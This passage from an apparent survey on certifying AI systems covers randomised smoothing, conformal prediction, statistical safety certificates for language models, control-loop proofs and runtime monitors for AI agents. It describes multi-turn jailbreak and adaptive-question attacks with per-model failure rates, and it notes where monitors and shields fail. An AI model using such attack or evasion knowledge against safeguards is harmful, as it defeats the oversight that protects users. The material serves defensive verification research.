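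*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a stronger guarantee for a whole conversation from bounds on single turns. It groups similar conversation states into modes, then bounds the chance of staying safe within a mode separately from the chance of moving safely to another. The resulting guarantee is about twice the one obtained by multiplying the bounds for each turn, but it can still be low for a long conversation. If every turn is safe with probability 0.9, multiplying gives 12% for 20 turns, and doubling that gives 24%. *CGRiC* applies similar reasoning to a single answer, in which one false claim can invalidate everything that depends on it.

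### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee that holds against an attacker, if the randomness comes from the certifier. Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier *f* and builds a new one, *g*, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that *f* picks most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x + e) = c\big], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

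Here *e* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let *p*_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and *p*_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that *g* gives the same answer for every input within a distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Take σ = 0.5 and a top class with probability of at least 0.99. The other classes share at most 0.01, so the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* is about 1.16.

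The proof uses the worst classifier that fits these numbers. Moving the input by a distance *d* moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. The top class loses the most probability if the 1% of copies that *f* assigns to other classes all lie on the side the input moves towards. Even then, the top class's probability falls only to Φ(2.33 − *d*/σ), which is 91% at *d* = 0.5 and reaches one half at *d* = 1.16.

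This distance is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a distance of 1.16 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel completely. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of an image in the VGG-16 benchmark, each value can move by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a large network, so we estimate it by sampling. By the zero-failure bound, if 299 noisy copies all get the same class, *p*_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The radius grows slowly with more copies, reaching only about 2.0 if 100,000 all agree. But the method uses only the network's answers, so the number of parameters and the type of arithmetic don't affect the proof.

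The certificate applies only to *g*. The original network *f* may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image, so a company that certifies *g* but deploys *f* has no guarantee. Deploying *g* means running the network hundreds or thousands of times for each prediction. A larger σ allows a larger radius but usually lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise noisier images.

### Conformal prediction

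Some components don't need to give a single answer. The refund network could return a range of payouts, and the shop would want that range to contain the right one 95% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any predictor into one with this property:

1. Set aside 999 past requests that played no part in training. For each one, have experienced staff decide the right payout.
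2. Run the network on all 999 and record how far each prediction is from the staff's decision.
3. Sort these errors and take the 950th smallest, since 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose it is $18.
4. For each new request, return the network's prediction plus or minus $18.

With the new request, there are 1,000 cases. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. There is therefore a 95% probability that its error is among the 950 smallest, in which case the range contains the right payout. This argument doesn't assume that the network is accurate. An inaccurate network has larger errors, so the shop gets a useless range, such as plus or minus $200, but the coverage is still 95%.

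The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but it may fail if the calibration cases are last winter's requests and the new case comes from this summer.

The coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose 90% of requests concern clothes and 10% concern electronics. A range that is always right for clothes and right half the time for electronics has 95% coverage, but it is of little use to electronics customers. The shop can calibrate each group separately, but then every group needs its own cases (at least 19 for 95% coverage, and many more for a stable result). The coverage is also averaged over the calibration sets the shop could have drawn. With 999 cases, the long-run coverage of the range the shop ends up with will usually be between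 about 93.5% and 96.5%.

Calibration can also determine when a component should refuse to answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) looks for the loosest uncertainty threshold that keeps an upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered questions below a chosen level. Sometimes no threshold meets this condition, and the method reports that. This happens mainly when the chosen level is very strict and the model either makes many mistakes or has an uncertainty score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

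*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests each question as it arrives rather than averaging over questions. It samples answers from the model until it can show with 95% confidence that the violation rate for that question is acceptable or unacceptable, or until it reaches a fixed sample limit. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would mislead more than 5% of the time here, because the method checks the count repeatedly and uses it to decide when to stop. It therefore uses "anytime-valid" intervals, which allow for repeated checking but are wider, and the user has to pay for the extra answers.

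### Certifying language models

With a language model, the reply is random as well as the prompt, because the model draws each token from a probability distribution. Recent certificates differ in whether they sample prompts or replies.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, sample both. Their framework, C3LLM, estimates how often a model gives dangerous help in a conversation of several turns. It covers 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Each has 100 questions related to a harmful request, and the framework links questions with similar meanings into a graph. A random conversation is a sequence of questions from this graph. In the "adaptive" version, the next question moves closer to the harmful request if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused. Another version picks questions at random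 and sometimes adds text designed to defeat the model's safety training (a jailbreak). For each scenario and version, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, had the language model GPT-4o judge the replies, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. These are the median limits for cybercrime:

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
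| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The intervals separate the models clearly, but they are far too wide to certify any of them as safe. Nova Premier's result corresponds to 50 conversations without a failure, which still allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each combination of scenario and version. Across all scenarios and C3LLM's four versions, that is about a million conversations per model. The intervals also bound only the rate at which GPT-4o labels conversations catastrophic, so GPT-4o, as the judge, is part of the trusted base.

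*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) samples only the prompts. For each prompt, it computes limits that are certain to contain the probability that the reply passes an automatic check. It does this by a form of branch and bound on a tree of possible replies. At each step it picks the most probable reply that it hasn't dealt with. If the reply is finished, it applies the check, and if not, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. Suppose finished replies with a total probability of 70% have passed and others with 12% have failed. The probability of passing is then between 70% and 88%, whatever the remaining replies contain. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding replies deals with all those above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

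The evaluation of BEAVER covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks: leaking real email addresses, writing insecure code, and continuing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary test requests with adversarial instructions. A prompt counted as risky if fewer than 90% of replies passed the check, and as safe otherwise. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one as safe, leaving 20 undecided. A sampling method that was also sound settled only 34 with the same budget, partly because it generates a full reply every time, even when that reply is a repeat of an earlier one.

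Since the prompts were random draws, a Clopper-Pearson interval extends the results to the whole distribution of prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 46% of the insecure-code prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B, and at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for every model. So far, BEAVER has been more useful for proving models unsafe than safe. Its "safe" verdict is also weak, because it allows one reply in ten to fail. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful output for one prompt, which alone can never show that the prompt is safe.

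BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through an API. Replies were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of replies to examine grows quickly with length. BEAVER probably can't handle a 500-token reply yet, unless the model gives most of the tokens a probability close to 1.

Both kinds of certificate depend on a precise description of the prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing one. A Lumos program sets a confidence level, a number of samples and a statistical method. It then describes how to generate a random prompt and how to judge the reply. Each prompt is made by picking connected items from a graph and inserting them into a template. Lumos runs this description afresh for every sample, but the samples are independent and identically distributed only if the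 outside tools treat each one independently and in the same way. If the judge is influenced by earlier replies, or its supplier updates it halfway through, the confidence interval is invalid.

In one example, Chaudhary and colleagues used a driving simulator to certify two models that answer questions about images. The models had to say whether a right turn was possible (it always was) and whether the car needed to stop for a barrier. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, from 200 images each:

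| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Right turn | Llava-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Braking | Llava-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |

Chaudhary and colleagues also ran BEAVER inside Lumos to check how well Qwen3-4B keeps email addresses private under adversarial instructions. When they drew one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for the share of replies that kept the address private was 94% to 99%. BEAVER, which covers every reply the model could give, bounded the average probability of keeping the address private between 52% and 76%. Both results can be correct, because default settings often exclude unlikely tokens. But someone who downloads the model can change those settings, so the second result is the better one to use for a model with public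 weights.

### When the distribution changes

The right-turn result for Qwen2-VL shows that a certificate can be a poor guide to performance outside its distribution. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather interval would expect at least 78% correct answers, but would get at most 10% in hard rain. No one could have predicted this drop from the clear-weather data, and the braking results moved in the opposite direction.

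Ordinary users change the distribution of requests by accident. If 5% of next year's refund requests are of a type that never occurred in the sample, and the component gets all of them wrong, a certified failure rate of 0.1% rises to about 5.1%. An attacker can change the distribution deliberately by finding one request that produces a wrong payout and sending it a thousand times. At a failure rate of 0.1%, finding such a request takes about a thousand random attempts, or fewer with a good strategy. Claude Sonnet 4's interval for cybercrime was much higher when the simulated attacker used adaptive questions. Updates change the component itself, so they invalidate a sample just as they invalidate a proof.

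One option is to certify a whole set of distributions and report the worst failure rate among them. Suppose the shop assumes that no type of request will become more than ten times as common as it was in the sample. The failure rate can then grow at most tenfold, so certifying a limit of 0.1% takes 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000. For conformal prediction, the same assumption means using the 995th smallest error instead of the 950th, which widens every range. Someone has to justify the factor of ten, and no factor covers types of request that were absent from the sample. If the set includes an attacker who sends the same chosen request every time, the worst rate is 100% if any request causes a failure, and ruling that out requires a proof over all inputs.

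Another is to keep sampling during use. If staff check 100 random refunds a day and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within three days. At a million requests a year, the component will have made about 80 wrong payouts by then. One failure doesn't prove that the rate has risen, since the old rate would produce one every ten days on average. If the shop looks at the results every day, it also needs anytime-valid limits. Random checks will probably miss an attack that makes up a tiny share of requests.

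The shop can also repeat the certification after every update. If it retrains monthly, it has to check at least 3,000 payouts by hand each month, which takes at least 250 hours at five minutes each. To be 95% confident that all twelve certificates in a year are correct, it needs about 5,500 trials for each one. For conformal prediction, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a less laborious method in 2021, which widens the ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run coverage near 95% even if the data change in arbitrary ways. But the method needs the right answer after each prediction, and the 95% is an average over time, so the ranges can miss repeatedly just after a sudden change, when the shop is most likely to need them.

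## When does a guarantee about one component hold for the whole system?

A refund depends on the network that picks the payout, the payment records that supply the price, and the bank that transfers the money. To guarantee the behaviour of the whole system, someone has to show that the guarantees for its parts fit together.

### Contracts between components

The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component gets a contract (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what the component assumes about its surroundings and *G* is what it guarantees. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, a run satisfies the contract if *A* ⇒ *G* is true of it. If the assumption fails, the component can therefore do anything without breaking its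 contract.

Suppose component 1 satisfies (*A*₁, *G*₁), component 2 satisfies (*A*₂, *G*₂), and *E* describes what is known about the world outside them. Then the system guarantees both *G*₁ and *G*₂ if

$$E \Rightarrow A_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E \wedge G_1 \Rightarrow A_2$$

Component 1 relies only on the outside world, and component 2 may also rely on component 1. If component 1 relies on *G*₂ as well, the argument can become circular. Suppose two fraud filters each guarantee to flag every fraudulent request provided that the other one does. If neither ever flags anything, both assumptions are false, so both filters satisfy their contracts while every fraudulent request gets through.

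Components can safely rely on each other if each one relies only on what has already happened. To handle the customer who files the same $400 request five times, the shop can add a ledger that tracks how much of the order's price is left to refund. The ledger guarantees that this balance is never negative, assuming that no earlier payout exceeded the balance at the time. The refund component guarantees a payout between zero and the balance, assuming that the balance isn't negative. The balance starts at the order's price, so the first payout can't exceed that price. The remaining balance is then not negative, so the second payout can't exceed it either, and the same reasoning applies to every later payout. The payouts on one order therefore never add up to more than its price.

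*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts of this step-by-step form, in which a component may assume *A* at every time step but must also guarantee *G* at every time step. The argument works for safety properties because any breach would have a first step, and neither component can be the first to commit one. It doesn't work for liveness properties, because two components that each guarantee to send a message once the other has sent one can both wait for ever.

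Contracts also require both sides to interpret the data they exchange in the same way, a condition that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. If the ledger writes its balance in cents and the refund component reads it as dollars, a balance of $400 becomes $40,000, even though both proofs are correct.

### A control loop worked by hand

Machines that steer themselves contain a loop of the same kind. Let *x* be the distance of a cart from the middle of its track, where anything from −1 to 1 is safe. Ten times a second, a network reads *x* and outputs a correction *u*, and the cart moves to

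$$x' = 0.5x + u$$

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's output satisfies |*u*| ≤ 0.4 for every |*x*| ≤ 1. Then |*x*′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The new position is still in the range the proof covers, so the same argument applies to every later step. A cart that starts in the safe range therefore never leaves it, even though the proof about the network covers only a single step.

If the verifier can prove only |*u*| ≤ 0.6, then *x*′ could be as large as 1.1, and the argument fails. The cart may still be safe. A network that computes *u* = −0.6*x* meets this bound and gives *x*′ = −0.1*x*, which brings the cart ten times closer to the middle at every step. But a network that computes *u* = 0.6*x* also meets the bound, and it gives *x*′ = 1.1*x*, which drives the cart off the track. The bound doesn't distinguish the two networks because it omits the connection between *u* and *x*, much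 as interval bounds omitted the connection between two units.

The remedy is to bound 0.5*x* + *u*(*x*) as a whole. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this by giving the verifier the controller and the equations of motion as a single calculation.

A verifier can also follow the loop for a limited number of steps. With |*u*| ≤ 0.6 and a start within 0.2 of the middle, the successive limits on |*x*| are 0.7, 0.95 and 1.075, so the first two steps are provably safe but the third is not. The errors also build up in real systems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce them by tracking how quantities at different time steps depend on each other. They write that the best existing tools don't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines.

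A safety proof for an older controller can make it easier to prove that its replacement is safe. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, replaces a conventional controller in a model of a Segway robot with a neural network, and gives a method for proving that the new system deviates from the old one by at most a constant ε. If the cart's old controller never output more than 0.3 in either direction, and the network's output stays within 0.1 of the old controller's, then the network stays within the bound of 0.4.

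### Invariant sets, barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

The cart's safe range is an invariant set, meaning that the system can't leave it once inside. Let *g*(*x*) be the state that follows *x* when the controller is running. To prove safety, it is enough to find a set that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and contains *g*(*x*) whenever it contains *x*. Lamport used the same reasoning for the message buffer.

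With many state variables, it is usually easier to describe the set through a function. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give conditions for a barrier certificate *B*, which in the simplest case are

$$\begin{aligned} B(x) &\le \gamma && \text{for every initial state} \\ B(x) &\ge \eta && \text{for every unsafe state} \\ B(x) \le \delta &\Rightarrow B(g(x)) \le \delta && \text{for every state} \end{aligned}$$

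with γ ≤ δ < η. The value of *B* starts at or below δ and can't rise above it, and every unsafe state has a higher value. For the cart with |*u*| ≤ 0.4, the function *B*(*x*) = |*x*| works with γ = δ = 0.9 and η = 1, provided that the cart starts within 0.9 of the middle.

For a system that moves continuously, the third condition limits how fast the system can approach the boundary of the safe set. Li and colleagues describe this set as all states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 and require *h* to fall no faster than α*h*(*x*), for some α > 0, so the limit becomes stricter as the system nears the boundary.

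A barrier certificate doesn't show that the system settles down. If the network always outputs 0.4, the cart drifts to 0.8 and stays there, safe but far from the middle. To prove that a system returns to a resting state *x*\*, engineers look for a Lyapunov function *V*:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

where κ is positive. *V* resembles a store of energy that loses at least a fraction κ at every step. For *u* = −0.6*x*, the function *V*(*x*) = |*x*| meets these conditions with κ = 0.9. The conditions have to hold throughout an invariant set, and every run that starts in that set then approaches *x*\*. The set of all starting points from which the system returns is called the region of attraction.

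Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes of inputs, but these sets usually have curved edges. Li and colleagues so choose a box around *x*\* and a threshold ρ. For every *x* in the box, the verifier must prove either that *V*(*x*) ≥ ρ, or that *V* falls as required and the next state is still in the box. All states in the box with *V*(*x*) < ρ then belong to the region of attraction.

Their tutorial also covers unpredictable disturbances, such as wind. If a disturbance can add at most *v* to *V* at each step, the states with *V*(*x*) ≤ ρ remain an invariant set as long as *v*/κ ≤ ρ. The cart's network can be treated as a disturbance too, with κ = 0.5. A bound of 0.4 gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so a cart that starts within 0.8 of the middle stays within 0.8 of it. A bound of 0.6 gives 1.2, and that range is wider than the track.

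### Letting a network propose the certificate

For most nonlinear systems, nobody knows a formula for *B* or *V*. Researchers therefore train another network to represent it, by penalising violations of the conditions at sampled states. As *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out, a network that meets the conditions at the sampled states may still break them elsewhere, so a verifier has to check the whole region. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the researchers add it to the training data and try again.

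Once the verifier has proved the conditions, it doesn't matter how the candidate was found. If the verifier is sound and the equations of motion are right, a badly trained network can waste time but can't produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues report that, for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, certified training gave a result that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

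The number of state variables is the main obstacle to verification. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a certified neural network that holds an iron ball at a chosen height in a system with three state variables. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New AI systems are teaching machines to verifiably function safely*, a group led by Jun Liu at the University of Waterloo verified a Lyapunov function for a system with 10 state variables, and reached 20 by verifying small subsystems and combining the results. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster verification algorithm but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

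Alavi and colleagues handled many more state variables, 13,659, by considering only monotone systems, in which raising a state variable or an input never lowers any variable at the next step. Many traffic models have this property, since extra cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars later. The method also requires that an unsafe state remain unsafe if any of its values increase.

Alavi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and train a monotone network *B*. If *B* is at most δ anywhere in a box, it is at most δ at the box's lowest corner. For each such box, they require *B* to be at most δ at the state that follows the highest corner. Every other state in the box is followed by a state no higher than that one, so one simulator run is enough to check the third barrier condition for the whole box.

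The largest system was a network of oscillators laid out like a power grid, and it took 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes. On Lotka–Volterra models, which describe interacting populations, two rival methods succeeded with two dimensions but not with three, even after 12 hours. The new method needed about 10 seconds for 100 dimensions. The rival methods don't use monotonicity, so the comparison mostly shows how much that assumption helps. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the system, because no finite number of simulator queries can prove it. For example, if drivers turned back when they saw a queue, the assumption could fail and a traffic certificate based on it could be wrong.

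### Vancomycert: a proof about doses without end

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof about a neural network with a proof about the system around it. The system is a controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units computes a dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network was trained on simulated patients dosed by a rule-based controller.

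The system must never exceed a concentration *C*_safe, however long the treatment lasts. Sirman and colleagues worked backwards from this to a property of the network alone. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) recommends this order of work and mentions only one earlier attempt at it, by Teuber and colleagues. Let *c* be the concentration when a dose is due and *f*(*c*) the dose that the network picks. In the model, a dose *D* on its own raises the concentration by at most *kD*, where *k* depends on the patient's blood volume and on how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The network property is

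$$c + k\,f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{for all } 0 \le c \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, the dose may add at most 6 at its peak. Since *k* is a fixed number, the property is linear, so the neural network verifier Marabou can check it. The check covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with any temperature and white cell count within set ranges. Marabou also proves that the dose is never negative.

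Sirman and colleagues proved the system property in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, by induction on the number of doses. The theorem requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. So when a new dose is due, the contribution of all earlier doses is falling from *c*. The new dose adds at most *k f*(*c*), so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

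A specification language called Vehicle connects the two proofs by translating a single specification into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq. This makes it less likely that the two tools work on different properties. But Marabou gives Rocq no proof to check, so Rocq accepts the network property as an axiom, and a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the result. Also, within 1% of *C*_safe, Marabou proves only that the dose is below a small ε, which then counts as zero, so a real device would have to withhold such doses.

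The gaps on the patient's side are probably larger:

- The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein.
- Someone has to estimate the constants behind *k* for each patient, and Marabou checks the network for one set of constants at a time.
- The theorem adds up only the doses that the controller gave, so as stated it doesn't cover drug left over from earlier treatment. The same induction could probably be extended to include it, since leftover drug declines too.
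- Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well the network treats infections. A network that never gave any drug would satisfy the safety property.

The proof also assumes that the network receives the true concentration, while a hospital has only a measurement.

### Why a camera breaks the chain

The guarantee can still hold with small measurement errors if the proof allows for them. Suppose the cart's sensor reports *x* + *e* instead of *x*, with |*e*| ≤ 0.1. If |*x*| ≤ 0.9, the reading is between −1 and 1, so the bound |*u*| ≤ 0.4 applies and |*x*′| ≤ 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85. A cart that starts within 0.9 of the middle therefore stays within 0.9, provided the error is at most 0.1 at every step.

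For a simple sensor, the manufacturer may be able to justify such a limit from physics. If the position comes from a network that reads camera images, no formula defines the possible inputs, so a verifier can't prove a limit for all of them. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that requirements for detecting objects in images commonly set a threshold on the error rate, which is estimated from samples. As with the refund requests, 3,000 random images without an error above 0.1 would support a limit of 0.1% on the rate of such errors.

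At ten images a second, a rate of 0.1% means one bad image every 100 seconds on average. A bad image can give the controller a reading outside the range the verifier covered, and then the contract permits any output. The cart may well survive this, but the proof no longer guarantees it. To keep the chance of any bad image in an hour below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 3.6 million, and showing this would take roughly 11 million test images without a failure.

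The test images may also come from the wrong distribution, because the controller influences what the camera sees. Images from carts near the middle of the track provide little evidence about images from the edge, where errors are most dangerous. ScenicProver's contracts avoid this problem by assigning a probability to whole runs of the system, but the result is then statistical even for the parts that a verifier could have proved. Bensalem and colleagues want to combine system-level tests in simulation with statistical guarantees for the learned parts, but they leave open whether and how guarantees at lower levels carry over to the entire system.

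The cart can be made safe by limiting its motor. If the motor can't produce a correction larger than 0.5, then |*x*′| ≤ 1 whatever the camera shows, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the network. Few systems can be made safe this way. A car, for example, has to detect a pedestrian before it can brake for one.

### Certificates for a development pipeline

A chatbot that searches a document collection before it answers combines data, a search model and a language model, each with its own test results. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to combine such results automatically. The framework stores each result as an assertion with six parts: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context in which it applies. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact data or model tested. The framework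 then uses rules to calculate assertions for the combined system, and automatically blocks the system's release if those assertions don't meet a set policy.

The rules vary in quality. In Zhao's case study, a collection of 8,000 documents with 95% accuracy absorbs 2,000 documents with 80% accuracy, and a weighted average gives 92%. That figure is correct for the merged collection, but users who mostly ask about the new documents will get accuracy closer to 80%.

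Another example combines two image classifiers, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, by having them vote. Zhao suggests the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative value for the pair, but that is too high to be conservative. Out of 100 attacked images, the first classifier might fail on 20 and the second on 40 different ones. The pair is then certain to be right only on the remaining 40, so a sound rule would give 0.4.

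Under a third rule, the claim that the chatbot is "truthful" depends on accurate documents and a reliable search. Neither requirement covers the model that writes the answers, and that model can misreport an accurate document.

Zhao doesn't prove that the rules are sound, and the chatbot is an illustration with example figures. None of the rules checks whether one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, and contracts depend on that check. The framework looks more useful for keeping records. When the shop retrains its refund network, the new fingerprint doesn't match the old evidence, and the software can list every claim that depended on it. Someone still has to produce new evidence for those claims and a valid argument for combining it.

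## Can a component that cannot be certified be held to a certified set of actions?

The cart with the limited motor stayed on its track whatever its network computed, because the motor couldn't carry out a dangerous command. The same approach works for software. Suppose the shop replaces its refund network with an AI agent, a language model that reads complaints and calls software tools to act on them. Nobody can prove what the model will write, but money moves only when an ordinary program receives a request such as `refund(order, amount)` and passes it to the bank. If that program first checks that the amount is between 0 and min(*p*, 500), every payout stays within the refund envelope, even if a fraudster gets the model to request $50,000.

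A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks each action while the system runs and can block or replace it. The proof has to cover the monitor and its connections to the outside world, but not the model, which can be any size and can change at any time.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try a new controller on a running machine without trusting it. The architecture combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a switching rule that determines at each step which one is in charge. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a backup that uses the older control laws of the 747.

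For the cart, which moves to *x*′ = 0.5*x* + *u* and is safe while |*x*| ≤ 1, the fallback can simply be *u* = 0. The switching rule is then

$$u_{\text{applied}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } |0.5x + u| \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the rule accepts the network's command, the test ensures that the new position is on the track. If it rejects the command, the cart moves to 0.5*x*, which is also on the track. Neither case depends on how the network computes its command, so the rule keeps the cart on the track even with the network that computed *u* = 0.6*x* and previously drove it off. At *x* = 0.95, that network computes a correction of 0.57, which would take the cart to 1.045. The rule applies 0 instead, and the cart moves to 0.475.

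The cart is an easy case because it drifts back towards the middle when left alone. A car needs room to brake, so the switch to the fallback has to happen while there is still enough room. In general, the rule should accept a command only if it leads to a state from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. Engineers can find a set of such states with a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function, and proving that either is valid is much easier for a simple fallback than for a neural network.

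Simplex discards a rejected command entirely, whereas other monitors replace it with the nearest safe one. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. If the AI asks for *u*_AI, the monitor sends

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{AI}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The constraint is the barrier condition for systems that move continuously. A command that meets it passes unchanged. The cart's version is |0.5*x* + *u*| ≤ 1. If the cart is at 0.8 and the network outputs 0.9, the monitor sends 0.6, which takes the cart exactly to the edge of the track. This method interferes less than Simplex but leaves less margin for error. With either method, the monitor needs an accurate measurement of the state. For example, a laboratory monitor that receives a reading of 60 degrees from a broken thermometer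 will allow more heating.

### Shielding a component while it learns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try some bad ones. Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, blocks dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. It needs a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then works out which states to avoid:

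1. Start with all the states that don't themselves break the specification.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In each remaining state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of battery per time step and must never run out away from its charger. The starting set excludes states where the battery is empty away from the charger. The next round removes states with one unit left and two or more steps to the charger, the round after that removes states with two units and three or more steps, and so on. The remaining states have at least as many units as steps. If the robot is four steps from the charger with five units left, it may wait for one time step, but it may not move further away. Blocking only the step that empties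 the battery would be too late, because no other action could then get the robot to the charger.

This guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the environment. If a heavy box doubles the battery use and the model doesn't account for it, the robot can run out of power halfway. The algorithm also has to examine every state in the model, so engineers need a model much simpler than the real environment.

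### Withholding the means to act

An agent without the password to the shop's bank account can transfer money from it only through a tool the shop provides. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the general principle that each program should have only the permissions it needs for its job.

AWS applies this principle in its gateway for AI agents, which sits between an agent and its tools. According to the AWS security blog, attaching a policy to the gateway blocks everything by default, and rules then allow particular tools under particular conditions. One of Amazon's example rules blocks customer refunds above $1,000. The rules are in Cedar, so a solver can analyse them. AWS argues that this approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent.

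### Which requirements can a monitor enforce?

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider argued that a monitor whose only power is to halt the run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so if it halts a run at some point, it would also halt every other run that begins with the same steps. Each run it rejects therefore has a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. Alpern and Schneider had defined a safety property as one for which every violating run has such a beginning.

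This rules out liveness properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer", since halting the agent can't produce an answer. It also rules out requirements that compare runs, such as "the payout doesn't depend on the customer's name", because the monitor observes only one run. Even some safety properties can't be enforced this way, such as "every request gets an answer within a day", because the deadline still passes after the agent is halted.

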